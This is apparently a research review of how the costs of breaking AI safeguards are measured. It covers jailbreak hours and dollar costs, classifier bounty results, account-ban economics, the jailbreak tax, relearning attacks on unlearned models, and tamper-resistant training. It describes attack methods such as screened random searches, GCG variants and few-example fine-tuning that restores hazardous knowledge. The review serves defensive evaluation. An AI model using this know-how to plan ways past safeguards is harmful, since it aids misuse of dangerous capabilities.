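Kurakin and colleagues tested how much the attacker's ability matters when the number of queries stays the same. Their attackers tried to use planted text to make a model take a harmless action unrelated to its task, with Google's external defences switched off. In the main comparison, three earlier Gemini models attacked Gemini 4 Argon with 150 queries per scenario and broke none of the 100 scenarios. Gemini 4 Argon, attacking a copy of itself, broke 13. A query limit therefore describes an attacker poorly unless the threat model also specifies who or what writes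 the queries.

Against the weaker Gemini 3.8 Flash, Gemini 4 Argon broke 65% of scenarios within 150 queries when it started each one from scratch, and 95% when it could reuse strategies that had worked in earlier scenarios.

The attack on Gemini 4 Argon also fails the doubling check. Slightly more than doubling the limit, from 150 to 320 queries, increased the number of broken scenarios from 13 to 34. The attack was still improving when the queries ran out, so an attacker with more queries would probably break more than 34.

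## Safeguards on deployed models: hours, queries and dollars

Defence papers rarely report the attacker's working time, but people who test the safeguards on commercial chatbots often do. Some give the hours an expert needed, others the hours a crowd of volunteers spent or the fees for an automated search. These figures are hard to compare because each leaves out a resource a real attacker would need.

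### Hours of expert time

A red team at the UK government's AI Security Institute looks for universal jailbreaks of leading models. The Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 compares two models released six months apart. An expert needed ten minutes to find and apply a publicly known technique to the first model. The team had to develop a new jailbreak for the second, which took over seven hours of expert work. The two attacks worked about equally well on requests for help with biological misuse, so the Institute describes this as a roughly 40-fold difference in effort.

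The ten-minute figure excludes the time spent developing the attack, which somebody else had invented, while the seven-hour figure includes it. The 40-fold difference therefore applies to the first person to break the model, not to anyone who copies a published jailbreak. Each figure also describes a single attack, so the comparison doesn't show how much the time varies between experts.

The UK AI Security Institute expects that a novice would take far longer to develop a similar attack. It also warns that a model's compliance may be weak evidence of risk, since the answers could be wrong or too hard for a novice to use. Xander Davies, who leads a red team, called hours a "pretty rough metric" in *State of Jailbreaks* (2025), a talk about that team. His team took about five hours to jailbreak one model for biological misuse but only about ten minutes for other harmful requests. Among recent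 models from different companies, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours. A claim that a model "takes five hours to break" therefore means little without the kind of request.

Davies credits the longer times mainly to companies' investment in filters and safety training, not to smarter models. In a public contest that the Institute ran with Gray Swan, models' scores on a science benchmark explained only about 10% of the variation in how well they resisted attacks.

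The Institute's testers can also have much better access than an outsider. OpenAI gave them prototypes of its safeguards, versions of its models with some guardrails removed, and the reasoning of its internal safety monitors. It also switched off some safeguards and enforcement so they could test parts of the system separately. An outsider with the same skill would probably need more time.

In spring 2026 the team took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The Decoder reports that the jailbreak worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied, and that the Institute could not verify how well OpenAI's final fix worked. The six hours and the earlier seven don't show a trend, because the six were for hacking and the seven for biology. Human hours also leave out the work computers do. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*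 (2026) describes the team using a program to send another model thousands of prompts until the model gave a recipe for a lethal mixture.

GPT-5.6 did not clearly take longer to jailbreak. The security company Penligent, citing OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), reports that the Institute found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI reproduced and fixed the specific attacks, but the Institute expected further red-teaming to find similar ones.

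### Anthropic's public tests

Anthropic has published the hours spent by a much larger group of attackers. Its Constitutional Classifiers are filters that check what users send to a model and what the model returns. To train them, Anthropic writes a "constitution", a list of rules about which content to allow, and has its model Claude generate many examples of allowed and disallowed content.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes two tests with human attackers. In the first, 183 participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours over two months on a prototype. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that would get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions, and nobody found one. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests and took too much computation to be practical.

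Anthropic then built a lighter version, which increased the cost of running the model by 23.7%. It tried 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts on the model, and 86% succeeded without the filters but 4.4% with them. In February 2025 it gave the public a week to try to get this version to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks to be universal and paid the four a total of $55,000.

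Anthropic estimates that the 339 participants who got past at least one question spent about 3,700 hours on the public test. Most of them still failed, and many probably tried the same ideas. The two people who found the universal jailbreak had only a week, so they spent at most 336 hours on it between them, even without sleep. Counting all 13,960 users raises the estimated total to over 10,000 hours.

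One universal jailbreak in 3,700 hours is very weak evidence for a rate. The 95% confidence interval for the average time per jailbreak runs from about 660 to 146,000 hours.

Anthropic's $20,000 prize for the first universal jailbreak gives a different estimate. By Schechter's reasoning about rewards, getting one cost at most $20,000 under the conditions of the test. But some participants may have worked partly for recognition and would not have sold their jailbreak to a criminal for the same price. The unclaimed $15,000 prize can't serve as the corresponding minimum, because it applied to the stricter prototype and required ten answers instead of eight.

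Two of these conditions made the attack easier than it would be in practice. Participants learned at once from an automated grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker might have to try the instructions to find out whether they work. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week, although it could normally study suspicious traffic and update them.

The successor system checks each answer together with the request, because attackers had got past the old filters by making one of the two look harmless on its own. A detector that needs little compute first reads Claude's internal activations and sends only suspicious exchanges to a stronger filter. This reduced the added computation to about 1%, according to Anthropic, and the system refused 0.05% of harmless requests during a month of use.

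*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), by Hoagy Cunningham, Jerry Wei and colleagues, reports over 1,700 hours of red-teaming against this system. No attack got answers to all eight target questions in as much detail as an undefended model would give. That alone is weak evidence of improvement, because at a rate of one universal jailbreak per 3,700 hours, testers would probably have found none in 1,700 hours anyway. The results of individual attempts are stronger evidence. Anthropic found one high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 attempts, the lowest rate of any system it has tested.

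The UK AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* later reported an automated attack that got past Anthropic's classifiers for about $330 in queries. The attack took months to develop and used accounts that were exempt from bans.

### What account bans add to the cost

The exemption matters because an ordinary attacker would probably lose accounts during the attack. Suppose a company bans an account after *b* blocked requests, and a replacement costs the attacker *a* dollars, including the time to set it up. An attack with *q* blocked requests then needs about *q*/*b* accounts, which adds about *aq*/*b* dollars to its cost.

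If an account is banned after 50 blocked requests (*b*) and each account costs $5 (*a*), an automated search with 100,000 blocked requests needs 2,000 accounts, which adds $10,000 to its cost. Someone who writes prompts by hand and has 500 of them blocked needs only ten accounts, for $50. Bans therefore mainly affect attacks that replace human effort with large numbers of queries. They also affect the development of a jailbreak much more than its later use, since a finished jailbreak that the filters don't detect triggers no bans.

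This calculation treats every account as separate. If the company can tell that the same person is behind many accounts, each replacement becomes more expensive, and a long search may become impossible. The calculation also assumes that the company acts immediately, but a slow review could let an attacker finish before the first ban.

Published figures on the resources an attack takes mostly leave out the effect of account monitoring and bans. In Anthropic's public test, the 339 participants averaged about 885 conversations each, a pattern that Anthropic says it could investigate in normal use. OpenAI lists account-level signals and enforcement among its safeguards for GPT-5.6, but doesn't estimate how much they add to the resources an attacker needs. OpenAI reports that its newer model, Astra, refused 91.5% of requests in the company's tests of hacking jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6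 Sol. These refusal rates don't measure the effort behind the jailbreaks or the effect of bans.

### How FAR.AI puts a price on a jailbreak

For FAR.AI's leaderboard, Timm and colleagues drew their 1,000 random combinations from the more than 100 million that 67 jailbreaking techniques can form. They count a combination as a universal jailbreak if it works on at least 75% of the harmful requests in one of five domains.

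The figures of $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro are FAR.AI's spending on each model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. It found 63 for Grok and 18 for Gemini, which implies total spending of about $3,700 on Grok and $5,000 on Gemini.

A real attacker may need only one jailbreak, so Timm and colleagues also estimate the expected cost of finding the first. They imagine an attacker who goes through the combinations in random order and stops at the first one that passes every test. The cost is

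price per attempt × attempts per combination × combinations tried × correction for near-duplicates.

The price per attempt is the average fee for one query, based on the number of tokens and the company's prices.

The number of attempts per combination depends on how the attacker tests. A sensible attacker first tries each combination on eight requests and drops it if fewer than four succeed. Combinations that pass get a full test of 103 attempts, including the first eight. That is enough to limit the chance of accepting a combination with a true success rate of 75% to about 5%, while keeping the chance of accepting one with a true success rate of 85% at about 80%. If a share *s* of combinations passes the first test, the attacker makes an average of 8 + 95*s* attempts per combination.

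The number of combinations the attacker tries depends on how common good ones are. If one in 50 would pass both tests, the attacker tries 50 on average. Timm and colleagues give partial credit to combinations that might pass by luck, and none to those that work half the time or less.

The last factor raises the cost when the successful combinations share most of their techniques, because a random search is more likely to miss ten versions of one idea than ten separate ideas.

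The table gives the estimated costs for the two models that FAR.AI broke. "Without screening" means the attacker gives every combination the full 103 attempts.

| Domain | Grok 4.5, with screening | Grok 4.5, without screening | Gemini 3.1 Pro, with screening | Gemini 3.1 Pro, without screening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $719 | $307 | $3,300 |
| Biological | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |
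| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $838 | $393 | $2,800 |
| Explosives | $164 | $925 | $316 | $1,900 |
| Hacking | $206 | $954 | $581 | $6,200 |

For hacking with Grok 4.5, an attacker who doesn't screen makes 103 attempts per combination, so the other three factors multiply to $954/103, or about $9.26. Screening barely changes those factors, because a combination that works 75% of the time passes the first test 97% of the time. The attempts per combination must therefore fall to about $206/$9.26, or 22. Setting 8 + 95*s* equal to 22 gives *s*, the share of combinations that pass the first test, as about 15%. If an attempt cost 10 cents, the attacker would try about 93 combinations, counting the correction for near-duplicates, and make about 2,060 attempts.

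*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) gives a simple average of only $24 for the same model and domain. The price of breaking one safeguard can thus be $24, $206 or $954, depending on the method. The order of the domains also changes. Hacking is Grok's weakest domain by the simple average, but in the table it is the most expensive of the four where FAR.AI found anything. A likely reason is that many of the hacking jailbreaks are close variants of each other or only just reach 75%.

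When Timm and colleagues varied their assumptions, Grok 4.5's median cost across the five domains ranged from $122 with three screening attempts to $323 with 30. Grok 4.5 remained the cheapest model to break and Gemini 3.1 Pro the second cheapest, so the ranking of models is more reliable than any of the dollar amounts.

### The $14,200 floor

Timm and colleagues give a lower bound of about $14,200 per domain for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, based on a standard 95% bound for a search that finds nothing. The same lower bound applies to the other two models in biology, where FAR.AI also found no universal jailbreak.

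This floor is hard to reconcile with the rest of the method. It is the same with and without screening, which under the published formula should happen only if nearly every combination passes the first test. If hardly any pass, as one would expect for a model that resists attacks well, screening cuts the attempts per combination from 103 to about eight, which would lower the floor to about $1,100. That is still five to eleven times Grok's costs with screening, but the gap is much smaller than with the published floor.

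The automated judge also makes some results uncertain. Timm and colleagues compared its labels with human labels for 600 answers. The judge counted 2.3% of failed attempts as successes but missed 23.6% of real successes, so the true number of jailbreaks is probably higher and the cost lower.

In biology, the judge missed 20 of 60 successes. If it missed a third of the successes for every jailbreak, a jailbreak that worked on every request would score about 67%, below the 75% needed to count as universal. FAR.AI could then have overlooked universal biology jailbreaks in all four models. But the judge's errors are probably less evenly spread, because FAR.AI found ten universal biology jailbreaks for the older Grok 4.3.

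### How much expertise saves

With expert guidance, 77% of the combinations tried on Grok 4.5 were universal jailbreaks (385 in total), compared with 6.3% in the random search, a gain of about 12-fold. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the share was 46.2% with expert guidance (231 in total) and 1.8% in the random search, a gain of about 26-fold.

The "expert" was one experienced red-teamer who chose which techniques to combine but did not tailor them to any model. To cover many kinds of attack, the red-teamer had to use each of 23 main techniques about equally often instead of concentrating on the best ones. A specialist attacking a single model could probably do better.

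A 12-fold gain would cut the average fee for a Grok jailbreak from $58 to about $5. The true saving is smaller, because more of the expert's combinations go on to the full tests, which also cost money. Even the maximum saving of about $53 is less than many experts would charge for an hour, so someone who already has FAR.AI's tools and wants one jailbreak of Grok has little financial reason to hire an expert. The saving is larger for Gemini, at up to about $267.

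On Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the same expert found nothing in 500 combinations. On the two weaker models, Timm and colleagues found that the expert succeeded most in the same domains as the random search. They conclude that the expert was better at exploiting known weak points but did not uncover different ones.

The price also excludes the work of building the collection. FAR.AI took most of its techniques from papers, code repositories and online forums, and usually rewrote them because companies tend to block widely shared prompts. Timm and colleagues left out adaptive attacks because they would have been too expensive to run at this scale.

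That omission matters most for the models that did well. Gleave reports that other researchers found a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models FAR.AI could not break, to help with cyberattacks. This doesn't contradict the $14,200 floor, which covers only FAR.AI's random search, but a buyer who read that figure as the price of breaking GPT-5.6 Sol would be misled.

### Do jailbroken answers get worse?

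An attacker who gets past a safeguard may still get a poor answer. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured this loss of quality in *The Jailbreak Tax*. Instructions for a weapon are hard to grade, so they made models refuse harmless mathematics or biology questions with known answers, then jailbroke the models and checked their answers. The "jailbreak tax" is the share of a model's original accuracy that it loses, counting only the questions it answers after the jailbreak.

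The rewriting attack PAIR reduced Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy on school mathematics problems by 91%, from 93.9% to about 8%. An attacker who needed one correct answer would have to collect about 11 times as many answers as without the jailbreak, and recognise the correct one. Other attacks barely reduced accuracy, including one that fills the conversation with examples of compliance.

A high success rate did not predict a low jailbreak tax, meaning a small loss of accuracy. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, PAIR and a related attack got answers to over 99% of questions, but accuracy fell by up to 26%. Nikolić and colleagues also compared versions of Llama with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters and found that, for most attacks, the loss was about as high in the larger models.

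In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) reached a different conclusion about stronger models. They applied 28 jailbreaks to five of Anthropic's Claude models and tested the models on harmless biology and science questions. The small model Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, while Opus 4.6, at its maximum reasoning setting, lost 7.7%.

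The choice of attacks probably explains much of the disagreement. Most of the jailbreaks that Zhu and colleagues used disguise the question in a code, and stronger models are better at decoding it. With PAIR, if the rewriting loses or confuses part of the question, a stronger target model can't recover that part. Zhu and colleagues also tried ten ways of asking each question and used the best result for each jailbreak, as a careful attacker would. Nikolić and colleagues did not optimise their questions in this way.

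Despite the newer result, some jailbreaks can make a strong model's answers worse. Anthropic found that some attacks on its older classifiers cut a model's score on a difficult science test from 74% to 32%. Zhu and colleagues also found larger losses on questions that need reasoning than on those that mostly need recall. Most of their 28 jailbreaks don't get past Anthropic's current classifiers, so the average is weak evidence about the few that do. The UK AI Security Institute's automated attack does get past them, and it reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by only about 2%.

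Results for longer tasks conflict. In a preliminary test by Zhu and colleagues, a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training lost 40% of its performance on an agentic biology task. Penligent, citing OpenAI's system card, reports that the Institute's jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 appeared to preserve its performance on public hacking benchmarks, even in long tasks. Zhu and colleagues, who all work at Anthropic, advise developers not to assume that a jailbreak makes a model less useful without testing that model and jailbreak on the same kind of task.

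## Unlearning and the data needed to bring knowledge back

Filters and refusal training leave dangerous knowledge in the model but are meant to stop the model from revealing it. Unlearning is meant to remove the knowledge itself. This is harder to test, because a model that answers wrongly may have lost the knowledge or may still hold it in a form that ordinary questions no longer elicit.

### Three claims and their attackers

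A researcher who reports that a model has unlearned virology could mean any of three things:

- **The model will not say it.** Asked a plain question, the model does not give the answer. This covers ordinary users, including those who come across the knowledge by accident.
- **Nobody can prompt it to say it.** This covers jailbreakers, and in its strongest form also attackers who use a copy of the model to search for a prompt that works.
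- **Relearning it takes as much training as learning it from nothing.** This covers attackers who can train the model themselves, and it is the only one of the claims that implies the knowledge is gone.

*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) defines removal exactly. Whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949, for example, is a fact nobody could guess. If unlearning removed the answer, the model's parameters would look the same had the other year been correct, apart from the usual randomness of training. In symbols, *I*(*U*(*θ*); *Y*) = 0, where *Y* is the answer, *U*(*θ*) is the parameters after unlearning, and *I* is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another.

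Many papers test much less than this. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) measures how well its method removes hazardous knowledge by accuracy on multiple-choice questions, which tests only whether the model will state that knowledge. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) tried more attacks, using an unlearned version of the open model Yi-6B whose accuracy on the removed material had fallen from 78.9% to 0%. Adversarial prompts, jailbreaks, hints in the conversation and compression of the parameters all failed to bring the knowledge back. That is decent evidence about prompting, but none of these attacks involves training, so they don't test the relearning claim.

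*K-Bench* (2026) describes a family of methods that corrupt the input or filter the output while the model runs, without changing its parameters. These methods cannot support the relearning claim, because anyone with a copy of the model can switch them off.

### RMU and the WMDP benchmark

Much of the research on removing dangerous knowledge uses a benchmark and a method from *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024). WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. The published benchmark has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, hacking and chemistry, and cost over $200,000 to develop. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%. The questions cover knowledge close to what a weapon-maker would need, but not the dangerous facts themselves, because publishing those would help attackers. A model with a low score probably knows too little to be much help, but a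 high score doesn't show that a model could guide someone through building a weapon.

The method is Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU). A language model passes text through a stack of layers, each of which hands a list of numbers, its activations, to the next. RMU picks one layer and retrains it together with the two before it, so as to minimise

‖new activations on hazardous text − *c***u**‖² + *α*‖new activations on harmless text − original activations‖²

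Here **u** is a fixed random direction, *c* sets how far to push, and *α* sets the weight on preserving everything else. When the input is hazardous text, the later layers receive something close to noise, which they cannot use. RMU doesn't change these layers, so any knowledge they hold is still there.

On the open model Zephyr-7B, RMU reduced accuracy on the biology questions from 63.7% to 31.2%. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%, although the model also lost some knowledge of introductory virology. Li and colleagues then ran the gradient attack GCG on a larger model, Yi-34B, before and after unlearning with an early version of RMU. GCG extracted answers from the original model in under 50 steps, but the unlearned model still produced only gibberish after 2,500 steps and more than seven hours on one GPU. They tested only two questions and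 did not adapt GCG to RMU.

Li and colleagues' claim was about prompting. They assume an attacker who reaches the model through a company's servers and sees only its output and word probabilities. They leave retraining out of the threat model because a company that hosts its own model can apply unlearning after any customer fine-tunes it and before anyone uses the result. They state that the method doesn't address relearning in open-weight models.

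### The relearning attacks of 2024

In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) attacked the published RMU version of Zephyr-7B with full access to its parameters. Training the model on virology papers could simply teach it virology again, so they also trained it on text that should not contain the answers, using between five and a thousand examples.

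An attack using ten examples raised the unlearned model's accuracy on hazardous biology questions from 29.9% to 61.6%. The original model scored 64.4%, so the attack recovered about 92% of the lost accuracy. The examples came from a set of general biology papers that the WMDP team had collected as knowledge worth keeping. MMLU accuracy fell by less than two points. With a thousand such examples, the model recovered completely.

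Łucki and colleagues ran the same test on two other versions of Zephyr. One used a different unlearning method, negative preference optimisation (NPO), and the other had only learned to refuse questions on these subjects. Ten examples recovered about 66% of the lost accuracy for NPO and 80% for the refusal-trained model. RMU was therefore easier to undo than ordinary refusal training, which it was supposed to improve on.

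The attack needed very little compute. It went through the ten examples three times, with at most 1,024 tokens per example. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so the total for a model with 7 billion parameters is at most 1.3 × 10^15 operations. A GPU that does 10^14 operations per second would need 13 seconds.

The prompting claim also failed. GCG had been unsuccessful partly because RMU's noise disrupts the calculation GCG relies on. Łucki and colleagues modified GCG to search for an opening text that stops the model from detecting that the subject is hazardous, and tuned that text on six questions. A single opening raised accuracy across the biology questions to 53.9%. But when they chatted with the model using such openings, its answers were often wrong and overconfident, so the recovered score overstates the help an attacker would get. Finding the opening also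 required a copy of the model, which the attacker in RMU's threat model doesn't have.

Another of their attacks reached 64.7% by subtracting certain directions from the activations. Its most effective version finds these directions by comparing the unlearned model with the original, but an attacker who had the original would not need the attack.

Deeb and Roger dealt with the reteaching objection more directly. They assembled sets of facts in which knowing some doesn't help anyone guess the others, such as the years of unconnected 20th-century events, and split each set into five groups of 157. They made an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model unlearn all five groups, retrained it on four of them (628 facts), and tested it on the fifth. The 628 facts couldn't teach the model the other 157, so any it got right must have survived the unlearning.

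They tested RMU and two other methods on three sets of facts the model had learned in its original training. After the attack, the unlearned models scored at least 88% as high as the original model did after the same retraining. That figure somewhat overstates the recovery because it includes what a model would score by guessing. For example, if the original model scored 60% on a four-option test, 88% of that would be about 53%, which is 79% of the way from the guessing score of 25% to the original score. By either measure, most of the knowledge was still in the parameters.

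### Counting the attacker's data

Neither attack took much computation, so a threat model for relearning mainly has to specify how many examples the attacker has, how close they are to the removed knowledge, and whether an outsider could get them.

How close the training data is to the removed material matters a lot, though results differ on how close it must be. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) found that a small number of examples from the removed material, or related to it, fully restored the knowledge in models treated with methods similar to RMU, while unrelated examples failed. This conflicts with the headline result of Łucki and colleagues less than it seems to, because their "unrelated" examples were still biology. Topic is not the only factor, however. In *Beyond Forgetting*, training on removed biology also brought back knowledge of hacking, and *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) attributes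 much of the effect of harmless data to its syntax (the form of the sentences) rather than its subject.

Many newer papers test unlearning by training the model on some or all of the removed material. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) uses a random tenth of it. *BLADE* (2026) trains on all of it once and reports that this weakens both its own method and a rival. These assumptions are generous to the attacker, because anyone who has the removed text could just read it or train another model on it.

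| Test | Training data | Amount | Result | Could an outsider get the data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Łucki and colleagues | General biology papers | 10 examples | RMU model rises from 29.9% to 61.6% | Yes |
| Łucki and colleagues | Papers on the removed subject | 5 examples | RMU model rises from 29.9% to 62.4% | Yes, from a public database |
| Deeb and Roger | Other facts from the removed set | 628 facts | At least 88% of the original model's score | Yes, if the facts are public |
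| *Spectral Unlearning* | The removed text | A random tenth | Recovery varies with the method | Only with the removed text |
| *BLADE* | The removed text | All of it, once | Both methods tested suffer | Only with the removed text |

The need for data is a weak barrier to restoring a model's knowledge of dangerous biology. The WMDP team built its collection of hazardous text from papers on PubMed, a public index of medical research, so an attacker can find similar papers there. Data would be a real obstacle if the knowledge existed only in private laboratory records, but a model would then be unlikely to have learned it.

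### Relearning cost as a ratio

Ten examples sounds like very few, but the number means little alone. Perhaps any biology model could pick up the subject that quickly. Deeb and Roger make this criticism of earlier work that reported only how long relearning took. The natural comparison is with a model that never saw the material:

relearning cost ratio = training the unlearned model needs ÷ training a model that never saw the material needs

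Both models must reach the same accuracy, and the training can be counted in examples, tokens or steps. A ratio near 1 means the unlearned model has no head start, so the knowledge is gone for practical purposes. A ratio near 0 means unlearning only hid the knowledge. The survey *Machine Unlearning* (2024) describes a similar measure, the Anamnesis Index, which counts passes through the removed data.

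In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained small models of 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology. They then retrained each model on biology until it predicted biology text as well as a model trained on all the articles. The model unlearned with RMU needed 13 million tokens, while a model trained without the biology articles needed 85 million. The ratio for RMU is therefore 13/85, or 0.15, meaning an attacker needs about 85% less data to restore biology to the RMU model than to teach it to the model trained without it.

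The result depends on what counts as never having seen the material, because medical and chemistry articles also contain some biology. A model trained without those articles, and without articles on the environment, needed 92 million tokens, which lowers RMU's ratio to 0.14. The difference is small here, but it could be large for a subject that overlaps more with related subjects.

An attack can take little compute even when the ratio is good. By the same formula as before, training a model of this size on 85 million tokens takes about 1.3 × 10^17 operations, or 22 minutes on the GPU that does 10^14 per second. The attack on the RMU model takes a little over three minutes. Even perfect removal can only make an attacker teach the subject from scratch, which takes little compute for a small model. The larger requirement is the text, roughly 60 million words if none of it repeats, but Wikipedia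 supplies that much biology for free.

Unlearned models can also appear to resist relearning because they are broken. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) attacked 11 unlearned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The RMU version, which still worked well in general, regained 27 percentage points. Some others regained little only because their general abilities had already collapsed. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) also does not count a model as robust if it has lost its usefulness. The ratio should therefore come with a test of general ability.

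Results may not carry over between kinds of data. *UNO* (2025) retrained image generators on 20 examples of the images they had unlearned. For handwritten digits, every unlearned model regained less than a model that had never seen the images, but for faces, every one regained more.

### Distillation and what the defender pays

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, showed why tests of a model's outputs can't establish that knowledge has been removed. They trained one small model on English and Korean and another, the "oracle", on English only. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the oracle's outputs on text in both languages until the two behaved almost identically. When they trained both on Korean, the bilingual model learned it much faster than the oracle. A randomly initialized model trained to copy the same outputs learned Korean about as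 slowly as the oracle.

This suggests a defence in which the developer first applies an ordinary unlearning method, then trains a new model from random parameters to copy the unlearned one, a process called distillation. The new model learns only from the unlearned model's outputs, so it mostly doesn't pick up knowledge those outputs don't reveal. In tests on Korean and on multiplication and division, distilled models relearned the removed material much more slowly than models that had only undergone unlearning, and in some cases nearly as slowly as models that had never seen it.

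The drawback is that the developer has to train a model all over again. Lee and colleagues reduce the expense with a method called UNDO, which damages the unlearned model instead of discarding it, and then repairs it by distillation:

damaged parameters = (1 − *α*) × unlearned parameters + *αβ* × random noise

The model is unchanged when *α* is 0 and fully random when both *α* and *β* are 1. More damage slows relearning but increases the compute needed for repair. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the resistance to relearning of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60–80% of the compute. It also required labels for only 0.01% of the training data, whereas filtering requires checking all of it.

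The evidence is weaker for realistic knowledge. On WMDP, with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, UNDO slowed relearning but reduced MMLU scores by 4.88% on average, and other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect that they repaired the model too briefly, since they used text equal to only 0.015% of its original training data. A full repair might do better, but these tests don't support applying the 60–80% figure to WMDP.

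The defender needs far more compute than the attacker. In the Korean and arithmetic tests, the defender repeats most of the model's training, while the longest attack lasted 500 steps. The exception is a company that already plans to distil a large model into a smaller, cheaper one, because it can apply unlearning before distilling and gain the added resistance for little extra compute.

Shilov and colleagues need much less extra compute because they intervene during the original training. Their method, SGTM, reserves a few parts of the network for the unwanted subject, steers what the model learns about it into those parts, and deletes them at the end. Relearning biology then took 92 million tokens, a ratio of 1.0 to 1.1 depending on the comparison model. Training on everything else became about 6% less efficient. But the developer has to choose the subjects before training starts, and the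 models tested were tiny by current standards.

Several 2026 papers also report better resistance from methods that need less compute. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) uses Deeb and Roger's attack and compares models that scored almost the same before it, so that a lower starting score isn't mistaken for resistance. The attack recovered less knowledge on both sets of questions when the paper's addition to an existing method was used. In *Spectral Unlearning*, a new way of updating the parameters kept a version of NPO close to a model that had never seen the material. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes another approach, training the model to stay unlearned under the worst small change to its parameters.

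*Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) is less encouraging, because none of the methods it tested, including its own, withstood 200 training steps of eight examples each. That is at most 1,600 examples, more than Łucki and colleagues needed but still a small dataset. The paper also confirms Li and colleagues' argument that a company hosting its own model can reapply the unlearning with little compute after a customer fine-tunes it. The relearning claim therefore matters mostly for open-weight models.

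### Unlearning for privacy and copyright

Researchers who use unlearning to delete personal data or copyrighted text can fairly argue that most of these attackers are irrelevant to them, because someone who could retrain a model on a novel already has the novel. A publisher is concerned about users who ask a chatbot for a chapter, so it may be enough that the model won't reproduce it. The developer also has an easier task, because it usually knows exactly which text to remove, whereas Li and colleagues wanted to use a sample of a field to remove knowledge of the whole field.

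The reply is weaker for personal data in a model that outsiders can train, because an attacker may hold some of the deleted records and want the rest. Deeb and Roger's attack imitates this situation. In one test, they taught a model random birthdays for invented people, then made it unlearn them. When the unlearning method was RMU, retraining on some of the birthdays recovered most of the others. With the other two methods, accuracy stayed below 35%. A model that had never seen the birthdays reached 31.2% after the same retraining, so those two methods nearly succeeded by the relearning standard.

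Deeb and Roger warn that this success may not extend to what a model learned in its original training, where the same methods failed. The success is still good news for a company that fine-tunes a model on customer records and later has to delete some of them. The company may also have to guard against accidents, since *Rethinking Benign Relearning* shows that fine-tuning on harmless data can bring deleted content back even without an attacker.

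## Tamper resistance and the length of the attack

Developers have tried many ways to make an open-weight model's safeguards survive tampering. Their papers usually state how many fine-tuning steps the attacker is allowed. In each step, the attacker's program runs a batch of examples through the model and adjusts the parameters slightly to make the desired answers more likely. These papers specify more about the attacker than most papers on jailbreak defences do, but outside researchers have broken some of the safeguards well within the stated number of steps.

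### Training against simulated attacks

The best-known method is Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), which Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. The developer first applies an ordinary safeguard, such as unlearning, and then repeats a cycle many times. In each cycle, the developer runs a simulated fine-tuning attack on a copy of the model, checks how the attacked copy handles hazardous text, and adjusts the original so that the same attack would achieve less. In symbols, TAR looks for parameters *θ* that minimise

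*λ*₁ × (average of *L*(attack(*θ*)) over the simulated attacks) + *λ*₂ × *R*(*θ*)

*L* is low if the attacked copy is still safe, *R* is low if the original still works well on harmless text, and the two *λ*s set the balance between them. TAR treats each attack as a fixed shift in the parameters, because calculating exactly how a change to *θ* would affect the outcome of a whole attack may not be feasible.

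The choice of *L* mattered a lot. When Tamirisa and colleagues rewarded the model for increasing the attacker's prediction error, the error rose sharply in the first few steps of an attack and then fell. Rewarding uncertainty instead, so that the attacked copy spread its guesses evenly over the possible next words, made the simulated attacks fail throughout.

TAR's threat model gives the attacker full access to the parameters but limited compute. An early version of the paper gives the example of "fine-tuning for 1,000 to 5,000 steps". The threat model also assumes that the attacker won't use a significant fraction of the model's original training compute, since anyone with that much could train their own model without safeguards.

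In that version, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model protected by TAR scored 24.0% on the biology questions in WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge, before the attacks and an average of 31.3% after them. The score of a model unlearned with RMU rose from 31.2% to 57.7%. Averaging over attacks makes a defence look stronger than it is, because a real attacker would keep whichever attack worked best.

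The early version of the TAR paper claims that attackers cannot remove the safeguard "even after thousands of steps of fine-tuning", and gives 5,000 as the maximum. The current version claims resistance to only hundreds of steps. Anyone who cites TAR's budget therefore needs to specify the version, since the two claims differ by a factor of about ten.

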